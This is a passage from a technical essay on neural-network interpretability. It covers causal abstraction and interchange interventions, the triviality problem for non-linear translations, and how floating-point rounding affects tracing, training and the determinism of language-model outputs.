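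Interchange interventions use only values that some input would produce, and the result depends on this restriction. No input makes h₃ and h₄ both equal to 1. If a researcher set both to 1, the rule "equal means 1" would translate this as B₂ = 1, and with a matching first pair the circuit would give C = 1. But in the network b would be 2 and the output would be 0.02, which translates to C = 0. The circuit therefore accurately describes how the network handles its inputs, but it may poorly predict what the network would do if damaged.

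### What the intervention rules out

A different circuit shows how much stricter this test is than comparing outputs. Suppose someone proposes that the network compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. This circuit gives the right output for all 16 inputs, because both circuits output 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1.

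We can distinguish the two circuits with interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the proposed account give the same output. It is 100% for the original circuit. If we match the rival's two comparisons to the same pairs of neurons, h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, its accuracy over all bases and sources is 50%, no better than chance.

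Matching the rival account's comparisons to other neurons would not help either. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set every hidden neuron to 0, but the first and third values are the same in (0, 0, 0, 0) and different in (1, 1, 0, 0). The rival account is therefore false, because we can't always tell from the hidden layers whether those two values match.

The true account also leaves a lot out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any simplification of this kind combines three operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. The XNOR circuit drops the second hidden layer, merges h₃ and h₄ into B₂, and treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "differ". Merging values can improve an explanation, as in an example that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to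 peck at anything red. Saying it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

### Trained networks and rotated variables

Training rarely produces a network this tidy. When researchers trained a network to compare pairs, they could not find separate sets of neurons that played the roles of B₁ and B₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that the XNOR circuit still fits this network if the activations are first rotated, so that each new variable is a weighted sum of many activations.

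*Causal Abstraction* includes a small example of a rotation. Two neurons receive two bits, x₁ and x₂, and mix them by turning them through 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Neither neuron holds x₁ by itself, but 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂ recovers it, up to rounding. To change x₁ without affecting x₂, a researcher rotates the two activations back into x₁ and x₂, changes x₁, and rotates the result forward again.

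In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method of searching for it. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many rotated variables to assign to each of the algorithm's internal variables. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until interventions on the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

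Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if, after some permitted translation of the system's variables, the algorithm satisfies the condition for causal abstraction. Whether a system implements a given algorithm therefore depends on which translations are permitted.

### Translations that can make any algorithm fit

In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple theories of computation are trivial, because with a loose enough mapping almost any physical object carries out almost any program. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring that the causes and effects inside the object match those in the program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this requirement is not enough if every reversible translation is allowed. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

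- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange intervention test, given the right translation between the algorithm and the network. This is roughly because, if a layer's activations identify the input, the translation can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and label the activations with the results. When an intervention on the algorithm should change the output, the translation can map it to activations that make the network produce the new output. The researcher then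 attributes to the network a computation that the translation performs.

The theorem does not apply to the hand-built XNOR network because the network breaks the second assumption. Its hidden layers cannot distinguish (0, 0, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 0, 0), so no translation, however complex, could make the rival circuit fit the network. Language models are less likely to be exempt. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely keep their inputs distinct before training, if we ignore floating-point rounding.

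The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they show that a computer can find such translations in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes, with copies saved at different stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the two names. With a non-linear translation, made from a reversible neural network, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it.

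The same happened to a lesser degree in small networks that compare pairs. With rotations, the algorithm with two comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third much worse, which suggested that the comparisons happen early. With non-linear translations, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. In untrained networks, the fit with non-linear translations was above 80%.

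Sutter and colleagues found the required translations hard to learn for only one of the algorithms, in which the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. That account stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, and they suspect that their translating network was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this difficulty limits the danger in practice, but the translations for the other algorithms were easy to learn.

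Geiger, Harding and Icard's main reply is to accept the theorem and deny that it is a disaster. With the right translation, a researcher can control the network in the algorithm's terms and answer every what-if question that the algorithm raises. They therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm, but deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Their position is consistent, but it means that we learn much less from knowing that a network implements an algorithm than most people would assume. We can't conclude, for instance, that the network would use the algorithm on an input nobody has tried.

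### Several descriptions of one network

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same set of network parts, and several sets of parts can fit the same algorithm, according to Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). A researcher who finds an account that fits therefore can't assume it is the only one.

Some of this variety is harmless, because descriptions that differ only in how much they leave out can all be true of the same network. For example, these descriptions are all true of the XNOR network: "It outputs 1 if an even number of inputs are 1", "It compares the first pair, then works out the answer from that result and the other two inputs in a single step", and the three-gate circuit.

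Other descriptions conflict. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a second circuit, in which one variable compares the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs:

D₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
D₂ = XNOR(XNOR(A₁, A₂), XNOR(A₃, A₄))
C = D₂

Here D₁ has no effect on the output. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is 1 and C is 0, and holding D₁ at 0 leaves C at 0. In the three-gate circuit, holding B₁ at 0 on the same input changes C from 0 to 1. Yet a reversible translation relates the two circuits, with B₁ equal to D₁ and B₂ equal to XNOR(D₁, D₂). If every reversible translation is allowed, then the second circuit implements the first, even though the first comparison affects the output only in the first circuit.

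The disagreement shows in how strange the matching intervention is. To imitate holding B₁ at 0, we have to hold D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that outputs 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. This amounts to rewiring the circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that when people resist saying that the second circuit implements the first, they are really judging that it would be a bad explanation. I would go further and say that if a researcher must install a new rule to make an algorithm's variable have its effect, that is good evidence that the system did not use the variable.

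Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks work in the same way, without deciding which account of them is right. Their method creates variants of a network by changing parts that have no effect on the task, so the variants should share the network's algorithm. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another. Two networks score 1 if a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

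Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count, built each into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting procedures scored 0.01 against counting procedures.

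On the task of completing sentences with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different mechanisms. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation.

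If the method holds up, a researcher could study a small model and apply the results to a large one that works the same way. But a high score doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, so the method can't settle which of two conflicting accounts is true. The method also depends on knowing which parts of each network are irrelevant to the task. Earlier interpretability work provided this knowledge for completing sentences with names, but Sun and Toneva had to find the parts of GPT-2 relevant to identifying parts of speech themselves, using an existing technique.

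### Approximate matches

The condition for causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, and accounts of trained networks rarely meet it exactly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* therefore recommends a graded version, and *Causal Abstraction* defines one. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between the two results, how to weight each intervention, and how to combine the distances into a single number. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of this measure.

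Another example is a description of addition that uses only multiples of ten. It rounds each number down before adding, so 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20, which gives 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The description is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the sum is for.

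A single number can also hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose we build the XNOR network with +0.99 in place of −0.99. The XNOR circuit then has an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%, and all the failures occur when both pairs differ. The circuit is the wrong algorithm for this network, which outputs zero only when both pairs match. Replacing the circuit's last XNOR gate with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, raises the accuracy to 100%.

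A more accurate account is not always better. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. The XNOR circuit fits this network imperfectly, while a circuit with a special exception for that pair fits it exactly. But only the imperfect account lets us say that the network gave the wrong answer because it mistook the two objects for a match, since the exact account makes that answer part of the algorithm. An exception is worth mentioning, but writing it into the algorithm can make the explanation worse.

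### Restricting translations and predicting new behaviour

The most common remedy for triviality is to permit only linear translations, such as rotations. This restriction makes sense because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can recover. For instance, the second hidden layer of the XNOR network gets the value of a by adding h₁ and h₂. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, while the most powerful non-linear translation scored nearly 100% throughout.

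However, linear translations could miss something real. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction in the activations and its position as a magnitude, which no linear translation can separate. They add that nobody has found a clear case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, count several findings about language models as evidence against linearity. They also found that linear translations were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so even a linear translation may learn part of the task. They recommend linear translations when researchers have reason to expect linear features, but offer no general rule for other cases.

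The other remedy is to check whether the account predicts what the network will do on new inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and we think she does it with the XNOR algorithm. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to compare pairs of arrows without further training. If she can't, whatever she used to compare faces did not represent sameness in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a similar result for language models by Huang and colleagues, who found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear translations helps predict how models perform on variants of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

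One of the suspicious translations failed this test. Sutter and colleagues learned a non-linear translation using one set of names and tested it on a different set, and its accuracy was low. Their other translations worked on new test sentences, but those sentences were not restricted to new names. The test's result therefore depends heavily on how different the new inputs are.

Failure on new inputs is harder to interpret than success, because the algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right and the search may have found a translation that memorised the names. Success is weak evidence if the same search also succeeds on an untrained network. The best evidence would be a simple translation, learned on some inputs, that works on very different ones and fails on an untrained network.

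### Conditions on a valid explanation

 Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions on a valid explanation:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and leaves aside the surrounding software, such as search tools or the procedure that picks each word.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network. A useful fiction doesn't qualify, even if it gives good predictions.
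- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose is not enough.
- It is falsifiable, so some possible result would count against it.

The triviality theorem threatens falsifiability. If researchers can choose any translation after seeing the results, no algorithm for the task can fail the test. They can avoid this by deciding which translations to allow before they start and saying what result would make them reject the algorithm.

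Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The rival circuit that compares the first input with the third is behaviourally faithful to the XNOR network but not explanatorily faithful. The three-gate circuit is much closer to being explanatorily faithful, although a strict reader could object that it has no step for the second hidden layer. Requiring a step for every layer would rule out many good simplifications.

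For an explanation to be faithful, there must be something it is faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, expressed in terms of the structures it has learned. This view is compatible with several true descriptions that differ only in detail. It is harder to reconcile with conflicting descriptions that pass the same tests, unless there is an independent reason to reject some of the translations they rely on.

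How much detail an explanation needs depends on what it is for. Someone who must guarantee that a safety-critical system works needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. For inputs of 0 and 1, the three-gate circuit gives every output of the XNOR network correctly and shows which comparison is at fault if a part fails. But it doesn't show that, with other numbers as inputs, the network will give the wrong output for two unequal pairs when one difference is more than 199 times the other. We have to look at the 0.99 to find that error.

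## How binary and floating-point operations differ when traced

The twelve-step trace of the exclusive-or network was easy to check partly because every number in it was a whole number between −2 and +2. Most networks use floating-point numbers, and subtracting one from another takes several steps. A trace that records those steps is far longer than one that records binary operations. How much the extra length affects understanding depends on its cause.

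### The 32-bit format

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that spell out a whole number E from 0 to 255, and 23 mantissa bits m₁ to m₂₃. Its value is

(−1)^s × 1.m₁m₂…m₂₃ × 2^(E − 127)

The digits after the point are binary, so they represent halves, quarters, eighths and so on. For example, 0.75 is 1.1 × 2⁻¹ in binary, which gives s = 0, E = 126 and a mantissa of 1 followed by 22 zeros. The 1 before the point is always there, so the format doesn't store it. The formula holds for E from 1 to 254. An E of 0 is used for zero or a number very close to it, and an E of 255 is used for infinity or "not a number", the result of operations such as subtracting infinity from itself.

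The 32-bit format works like scientific notation with about seven significant figures. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. The gap doubles at every power of two, so between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216 the format contains only whole numbers, and from there to 33,554,432 it contains only even ones. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines such formats for any number of exponent and mantissa bits. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers about the same range as the 32-bit format, but the next number after 1 is 1.0078125.

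### One subtraction, step by step

Subtracting 0.75 from 4 takes five steps:

| Step | Working in binary |
|---|---|
| Compare magnitudes | 4 is larger than 0.75, so the result will be positive |
| Align exponents | 4 is 1.00 × 2²; 0.75 is 1.1 × 2⁻¹, which becomes 0.0011 × 2² |
| Subtract mantissas | 1.0000 − 0.0011 = 0.1101 |
| Normalise | 0.1101 × 2² becomes 1.101 × 2¹ |
| Round | 1.101 fits into 23 digits after the point, so the result is exactly 3.25 |

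The last step matters when the digits don't fit. If the mantissa had only two bits, 1.101 would lie halfway between 1.10 and 1.11. The usual rule is to round to the nearest number and break ties by choosing the number that ends in 0, so the result would be 1.10 × 2¹, which is 3.

Multiplying two binary values has only four cases, (+1)(+1), (+1)(−1), (−1)(+1) and (−1)(−1), which fit in a one-line table. Floating-point multiplication skips the exponent alignment that addition needs, but it still has to add the exponents, multiply two 24-bit mantissas, normalise and round. A table for any operation on two 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 quintillion, and a computer filling in a billion rows a second would take nearly 600 years to complete it.

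### When the order of addition matters

Rounding breaks a rule of ordinary algebra, which is that we can group the terms of a sum however we like. In the 32-bit format,

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Just above 16,777,216, single-precision floating point can represent only even integers. The exact sum of 16,777,216 + 1 is halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the tie rule rounds it to 16,777,216. Adding another 1 gives 16,777,216 again. But if the two 1s are added first, their sum is exactly 2, and adding that to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218, which the format can represent.

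The order of addition can also change the result when the numbers are small. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If we add the two smaller numbers first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If we add either of them to 1 first, it is lost to rounding, and so is the other, leaving 1. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but the result of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order.

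A neuron's formula adds up the products of inputs and weights without specifying the order. The order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change a floating-point result because of rounding. Park and colleagues therefore have to make the order part of the network's definition to say exactly what a floating-point network computes. There are three ways to add three numbers two at a time, and over 34 million ways to add ten. A binary neuron avoids the problem because its products are all +1 or −1. The 32-bit floating-point format contains every whole number up to 16,777,216, so adding 4,096 of these products gives the same result in any order.

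### A Petri net that trains a network

Even a binary neural network needs floating-point numbers while it trains. Tarraf, Chan and colleagues (2026) show how much this adds to a detailed model in *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models*. They built a Petri net, the kind of model behind the twelve-step trace, that covers both the forward pass and the training of a small exclusive-or network. The network has six weights and the same layout as the one in that trace. After each example, the Petri net replaces each weight w with w − J, where J is the derivative of the loss multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of the update.

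The net represents each of a weight's 32 bits with two places, one for 0 and one for 1. To subtract J, it compares the two numbers bit by bit, starting with the most significant, until it finds a difference. It then shifts the mantissas one bit at a time to align them, and adds or subtracts them bit by bit, carrying where necessary. Finally, it shifts the result until the leading bit is 1 and calculates the new exponent from the number of shifts.

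Tarraf and colleagues count the places, transitions and arrows in each part of the net:

| Part of the Petri net | Elements |
|---|---|
| Sign function on a neuron's sum | 11 |
| Multiplying two binary values | 21 |
| Multiplying the learning rate by a gradient | 129 |
| Storing a 32-bit weight and taking its sign | 694 |
| Updating one 32-bit weight | 13,810 |
| Whole model | 92,211 |

The six weight updates contain 82,860 elements, 90% of the model. The arithmetic of the forward pass uses only about 300, not counting those that load the inputs and store the weights.

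Even at this size, the net can shift mantissas in only one direction to match their exponents, which limits the weights to values between −2 and 2. The learning rate must be one of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the network has no biases. Tarraf and colleagues argue that the limit on the weights does no harm, since very large weights can destabilise a binary network.

Tarraf and colleagues ran the net alongside an ordinary program for the same network, with the same starting weights and a learning rate of 0.6, for 100 epochs, each a pass through all four training examples. The average losses were the same at first but differed from about epoch 3, and by the end the net's loss was about 10% lower. The net was supposed to reproduce the program, so its lower loss is not a success. They trace the discrepancy to the weight updates but don't say which step is responsible.

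The known simplifications don't easily explain why the two runs differ. Tarraf and colleagues' list of steps has no rounding, so the last digit of a weight could differ. But each update moves a weight by 0.6 or leaves it alone, so that difference would affect training only if a weight landed almost exactly on 0, where its sign changes, or on 1 or −1, beyond which the updates stop. The limit of 2 doesn't seem to be the cause either, since a weight that can still change is at most 1 in size and can't reach 2 in one step. A mistake in some rarer case of the subtraction seems more likely. Tarraf and colleagues used software to check that no place ever holds two tokens and that the net never gets stuck, but a net can pass both checks and still subtract wrongly. Comparing each weight's bits in the two runs, up to the first bit that differs, should reveal the mistake.

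### How the Petri net grows

Tarraf and colleagues also estimate the size of the Petri net for networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They say that the model undergoes a "combinatorial explosion" as the number of neurons increases. Their own figures don't support this description:

| Hidden neurons | Weights | Estimated elements |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 101,632 | 2.343 billion |
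| 256 | 203,264 | 4.686 billion |
| 256, then 128 | 234,752 | 5.412 billion |

Each estimate is about 23,053 times the number of weights, so doubling the hidden layer, which doubles the number of weights, also doubles the estimate. Two billion elements is too many to read, but the growth is necessarily linear because Tarraf and colleagues get the estimates by multiplication. They divide the size of the exclusive-or model by four, the number of connections from its inputs to its hidden neurons, and multiply by the number of connections in the larger network. The exclusive-or network has six weights in all, so dividing by six would be more consistent and would reduce the estimate for the smallest digit reader to about 1.6 billion.

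The true growth is probably somewhat faster than linear, because some parts must become bigger as well as more numerous. A sum of two signs has three possible values, and a sum of 784 signs has 785. If the net adds the signs one at a time, with a transition for each combination of running total and next sign, the part that computes the sum grows with the square of the number of inputs. The net doesn't need a separate transition for every pattern of 784 signs, which would cause a combinatorial explosion.

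The phrase describes the number of states much better than the size of the network. Six 32-bit weights can take 2¹⁹² combinations of values, and each extra weight multiplies that number by about four billion.

### Three reasons a floating-point trace is longer

Comparing the sizes of 11 and 13,810 mixes three things: how many values the numbers can take, which level of description the model uses, and whether a short law describes the operation closely enough. The comparison therefore doesn't show that binary operations are simple by nature and floating-point operations are not. Computers carry out floating-point operations with logic gates, so a floating-point operation is itself an arrangement of binary operations. And a person who knows some arithmetic can write the entire weight update as w − J.

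The Petri net needs so many elements because a 32-bit number can take so many values. If Tarraf and colleagues had given each 32-bit number its own place, as they did each binary value, subtraction would have needed around 18 quintillion transitions. Splitting the numbers into bits reduced this to a few thousand. The sign function shows the effect of the number of values most clearly, because the net applies the same rule to two kinds of input. A neuron's sum, after clipping, can be only −1, 0 or +1, and its sign function has 11 elements. A weight has over four billion possible bit patterns, and the part that stores it and takes its sign has 694 elements. The sign bit is almost enough to determine a weight's sign, and the other 31 bits are needed only to recognise "negative zero", a second way of writing zero that the format allows.

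Some floating-point formats have few possible values. For the 8-bit formats that some networks use, a complete multiplication table has 65,536 rows, which a computer could print in a moment. Binary networks can also produce many values, such as the sums in Courbariaux and colleagues' binary network for reading digits, which can take 4,097 different values.

The Petri net represents different quantities at different levels of detail. A value of +1 is a single token, while a weight is a row of 32 bits. In the net, a weight update is over 600 times the size of a binary multiplication. In a description at the level of arithmetic, multiplying two signs and subtracting J from w are each one step. The ratio therefore depends on the chosen level of description and doesn't measure how hard subtraction is to understand.

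A short rule matters more for understanding than binary values or a small table. "Subtract J from w" covers all 18 quintillion cases, and rounding changes the result by at most about six parts in 100 million, so nobody needs the table. By contrast, a function of 20 binary inputs could have each of its outputs set by a coin toss. Its table would have only about a million rows, but there would almost certainly be no rule much shorter than the table, so the function would be harder to understand than subtraction.

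There is also a short law that is exactly true: subtract, then round to the nearest number in the format. But it is much less useful when there are many operations, because we can't freely rearrange or combine them. For example, the explanation of the ReLU network that implements three XNOR gates depended on replacing a long formula with |a − b| − 0.99(a + b). With rounding, such replacements are only approximately right. Most higher-level descriptions of floating-point networks therefore rely on the approximate law, which is good enough when later steps keep small errors small but can fail badly otherwise.

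### A linear network that computes by rounding

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) gives an early example of failure. A linear network has no ReLU or other nonlinear function between its layers, so each layer only takes weighted sums. In ordinary algebra, a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so such a network can do no more than a single layer can, however many layers it has.

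With 32-bit numbers this isn't quite true. The smallest positive number that the formula above can give, which we'll call "min", is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The format can represent smaller numbers, but some software replaces them with zero to save time. With such software, adding 2.5 min, −1.6 min and min in that order gives min, because the first two add up to 0.9 min, which becomes zero. If we start with the last two, they add up to −0.6 min, which also becomes zero, and the total is 2.5 min. Both results are far from the exact answer, 1.9 min.

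OpenAI used this effect in place of the missing nonlinearity. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and classified handwritten digits, and its code scaled the activations down to around 10⁻³⁸. Backpropagation can't exploit the effect because it calculates derivatives as if the network were linear, so OpenAI used evolution strategies, which estimate how to change the weights without calculating derivatives. The network reached over 99% accuracy on the training images and 96.7% on the test images, compared with 94% and 92% when trained with ordinary backpropagation. The training methods differed, but no method could make a truly linear network do more than a single layer can.

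Describing this network only by its weighted sums leaves out the step that lets it do better than a single layer. After taking weighted sums, each layer sets any result smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹²⁶ to zero. Adding that step is enough to correct the description.

More recent theory suggests that rounding can do much more than this. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang et al., 2025) proves that a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications can simulate any floating-point program that takes finite numbers and eventually stops. With exact real numbers, these operations can compute only polynomials, so the ability to compute anything else must come from the limits of the floating-point format. Park and colleagues show that networks using ReLU or most other common activation functions can exactly represent every function from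 one set of floating-point numbers to another, whatever the order of addition. Networks using cosine can't do this in several formats, because their first layer can't distinguish every pair of inputs. These theorems establish what some network could do, but not that ordinary training produces networks that compute by rounding. OpenAI had to make a deliberate effort to get one.

### Rounding errors in training

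Rounding can still disrupt ordinary training. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that learn to add numbers modulo 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Networks often learn the training examples quickly but solve new ones only much later, which is known as grokking. Sometimes they never solve the new ones, and Prieto and colleagues trace this failure to rounding in one sum in the loss function.

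The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose there are only two answers, and the correct one has a logit of 17 and the other a logit of 0. The probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁷). Since e⁻¹⁷ is about 0.00000004, adding it to 1 in 32 bits gives exactly 1. The probability is then 1, and the loss and its derivative with respect to the correct answer's logit are both 0. Training on this example therefore doesn't raise the correct logit, although it would raise it slightly in exact arithmetic.

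In the experiments, the networks stopped improving on new examples when this began to happen, which was earlier in 32 bits than in 64. With few training examples, the problem began before they had improved at all. A version of softmax that avoids adding such unequal numbers allowed the networks to learn the general rule. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a similar limit for addition modulo 31. Standard training stalls in bfloat16 when the correct logit leads by about 5.5, and becomes unstable in 32 bits when it leads by about 16.6. With a corrected loss, the network solved every new example in both formats.

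Rounding also explains why the loss sometimes shoots up at regular intervals in long training runs, which researchers had attributed to the way training searches for good weights. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that these spikes disappear if the loss alone is computed in 64 bits and everything else stays in 32. In exact arithmetic, the derivatives for the different answers add up to zero. When rounding removes the derivative for the correct answer and keeps the others, all the weights in the last layer drift in a common direction, and the drift reinforces itself. Eventually the correct answer loses its lead on some examples, its derivative reappears, and the next update is about 50 times the usual size. Studying the equations of exact training would not reveal this mechanism, because they leave out rounding.

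*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) examines a different source of error, in a fast method of calculating attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The method's rounding errors tend to go in the same direction, so they build up instead of cancelling, and training can collapse. A small change that removes the bias keeps training stable.

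### Language models that change their answers

Rounding can also change what a trained language model writes. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different responses when it was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

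Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics chip 1,000 times gives results that agree to the last bit, and that the forward pass of a language model hardly ever uses operations whose order depends on which core finishes first. This contradicts a common explanation of why results vary between runs, which was that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues had described the order of addition in this way.

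The number of prompts that the server processes together, called the batch size, varies with how many people are using it. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum. With a small one, the software may divide each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then combine the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the logits. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used system for running language models, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another remedy.

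The errors are tiny, but they can change which token is most probable when two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a small Qwen model with 16-bit numbers. They compared the model's most probable next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 points. At all of them, the two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of the 32,640 points. No token changed when the model processed each text alone a second time.

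They also varied the number format. The smallest changes in the gap between the two leading logits were eight times as large in bfloat16 as in the other 16-bit format, which has three more mantissa bits, as expected from the difference in precision. In 32 bits, no preferred tokens changed. The effect also depends on details unrelated to the text's content. For one model in bfloat16 with a batch size of 8, batching changed the gap at more than half the points in 384-token texts but at none in 512-token texts.

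When a model writes a long answer, a single changed token can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues gave models mathematics and programming problems under 12 combinations of batch size, chip type and number of chips. For one model that reasons at length before answering, the standard deviation in accuracy on a set of competition problems was 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32 bits.

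Whether an explanation has to mention the order of addition depends on the question. The order is irrelevant to why the model places Feynman's birth in New York, since both continuations do that and both are correct. But the order and the near tie between the two continuations together explain why one user got "Queens, New York" and another got "New York City". A researcher who records a trace by running the first user's prompt alone may not reproduce the text that the user saw. To trace the original run, she would need to know how many other requests the server was handling at the time.

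## Whether networks built from binary operations are easier to explain

Binary networks have short traces and mostly avoid rounding, but the best argument that they are easier to explain is that we can translate them exactly into logical formulas. This works because a binary neuron's output has only two possible values, which we can treat as true and false. Given these formulas, a program called a satisfiability (SAT) solver can prove facts about all of the network's inputs without running the network on each one.

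### Translating a neuron into logic

Recall that the weighted sum of a binary neuron is 2m − n when m of its n inputs match their weights. Suppose the neuron outputs +1 when this sum is at least θ. Rearranging 2m − n ≥ θ gives

m ≥ (θ + n)/2

so the neuron only has to count matches and compare the count with a threshold τ, which is (θ + n)/2 rounded up to a whole number. Batch normalisation only moves the threshold or reverses the comparison.

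*A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (Baaj and Prade, 2026) gives the example of a neuron with weights +1, +1, −1 and +1 and θ = 0. Here τ is 2, so the neuron outputs +1 whenever at least two inputs match their weights. This gives six rules, one for each pair of inputs, such as "If x₁ is +1 and x₃ is −1, the neuron outputs +1." The input (+1, −1, +1, −1) has only one match, so the output is −1. If x₂ changes to +1, the first two inputs match, and the rule for that pair explains why the output is now +1.

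Their main result is that a binary neuron computes a Sugeno integral, a formula that decision theorists use to combine ratings on several criteria:

S(z) = the maximum, over all sets A of criteria, of min(μ(A), the lowest zᵢ in A)

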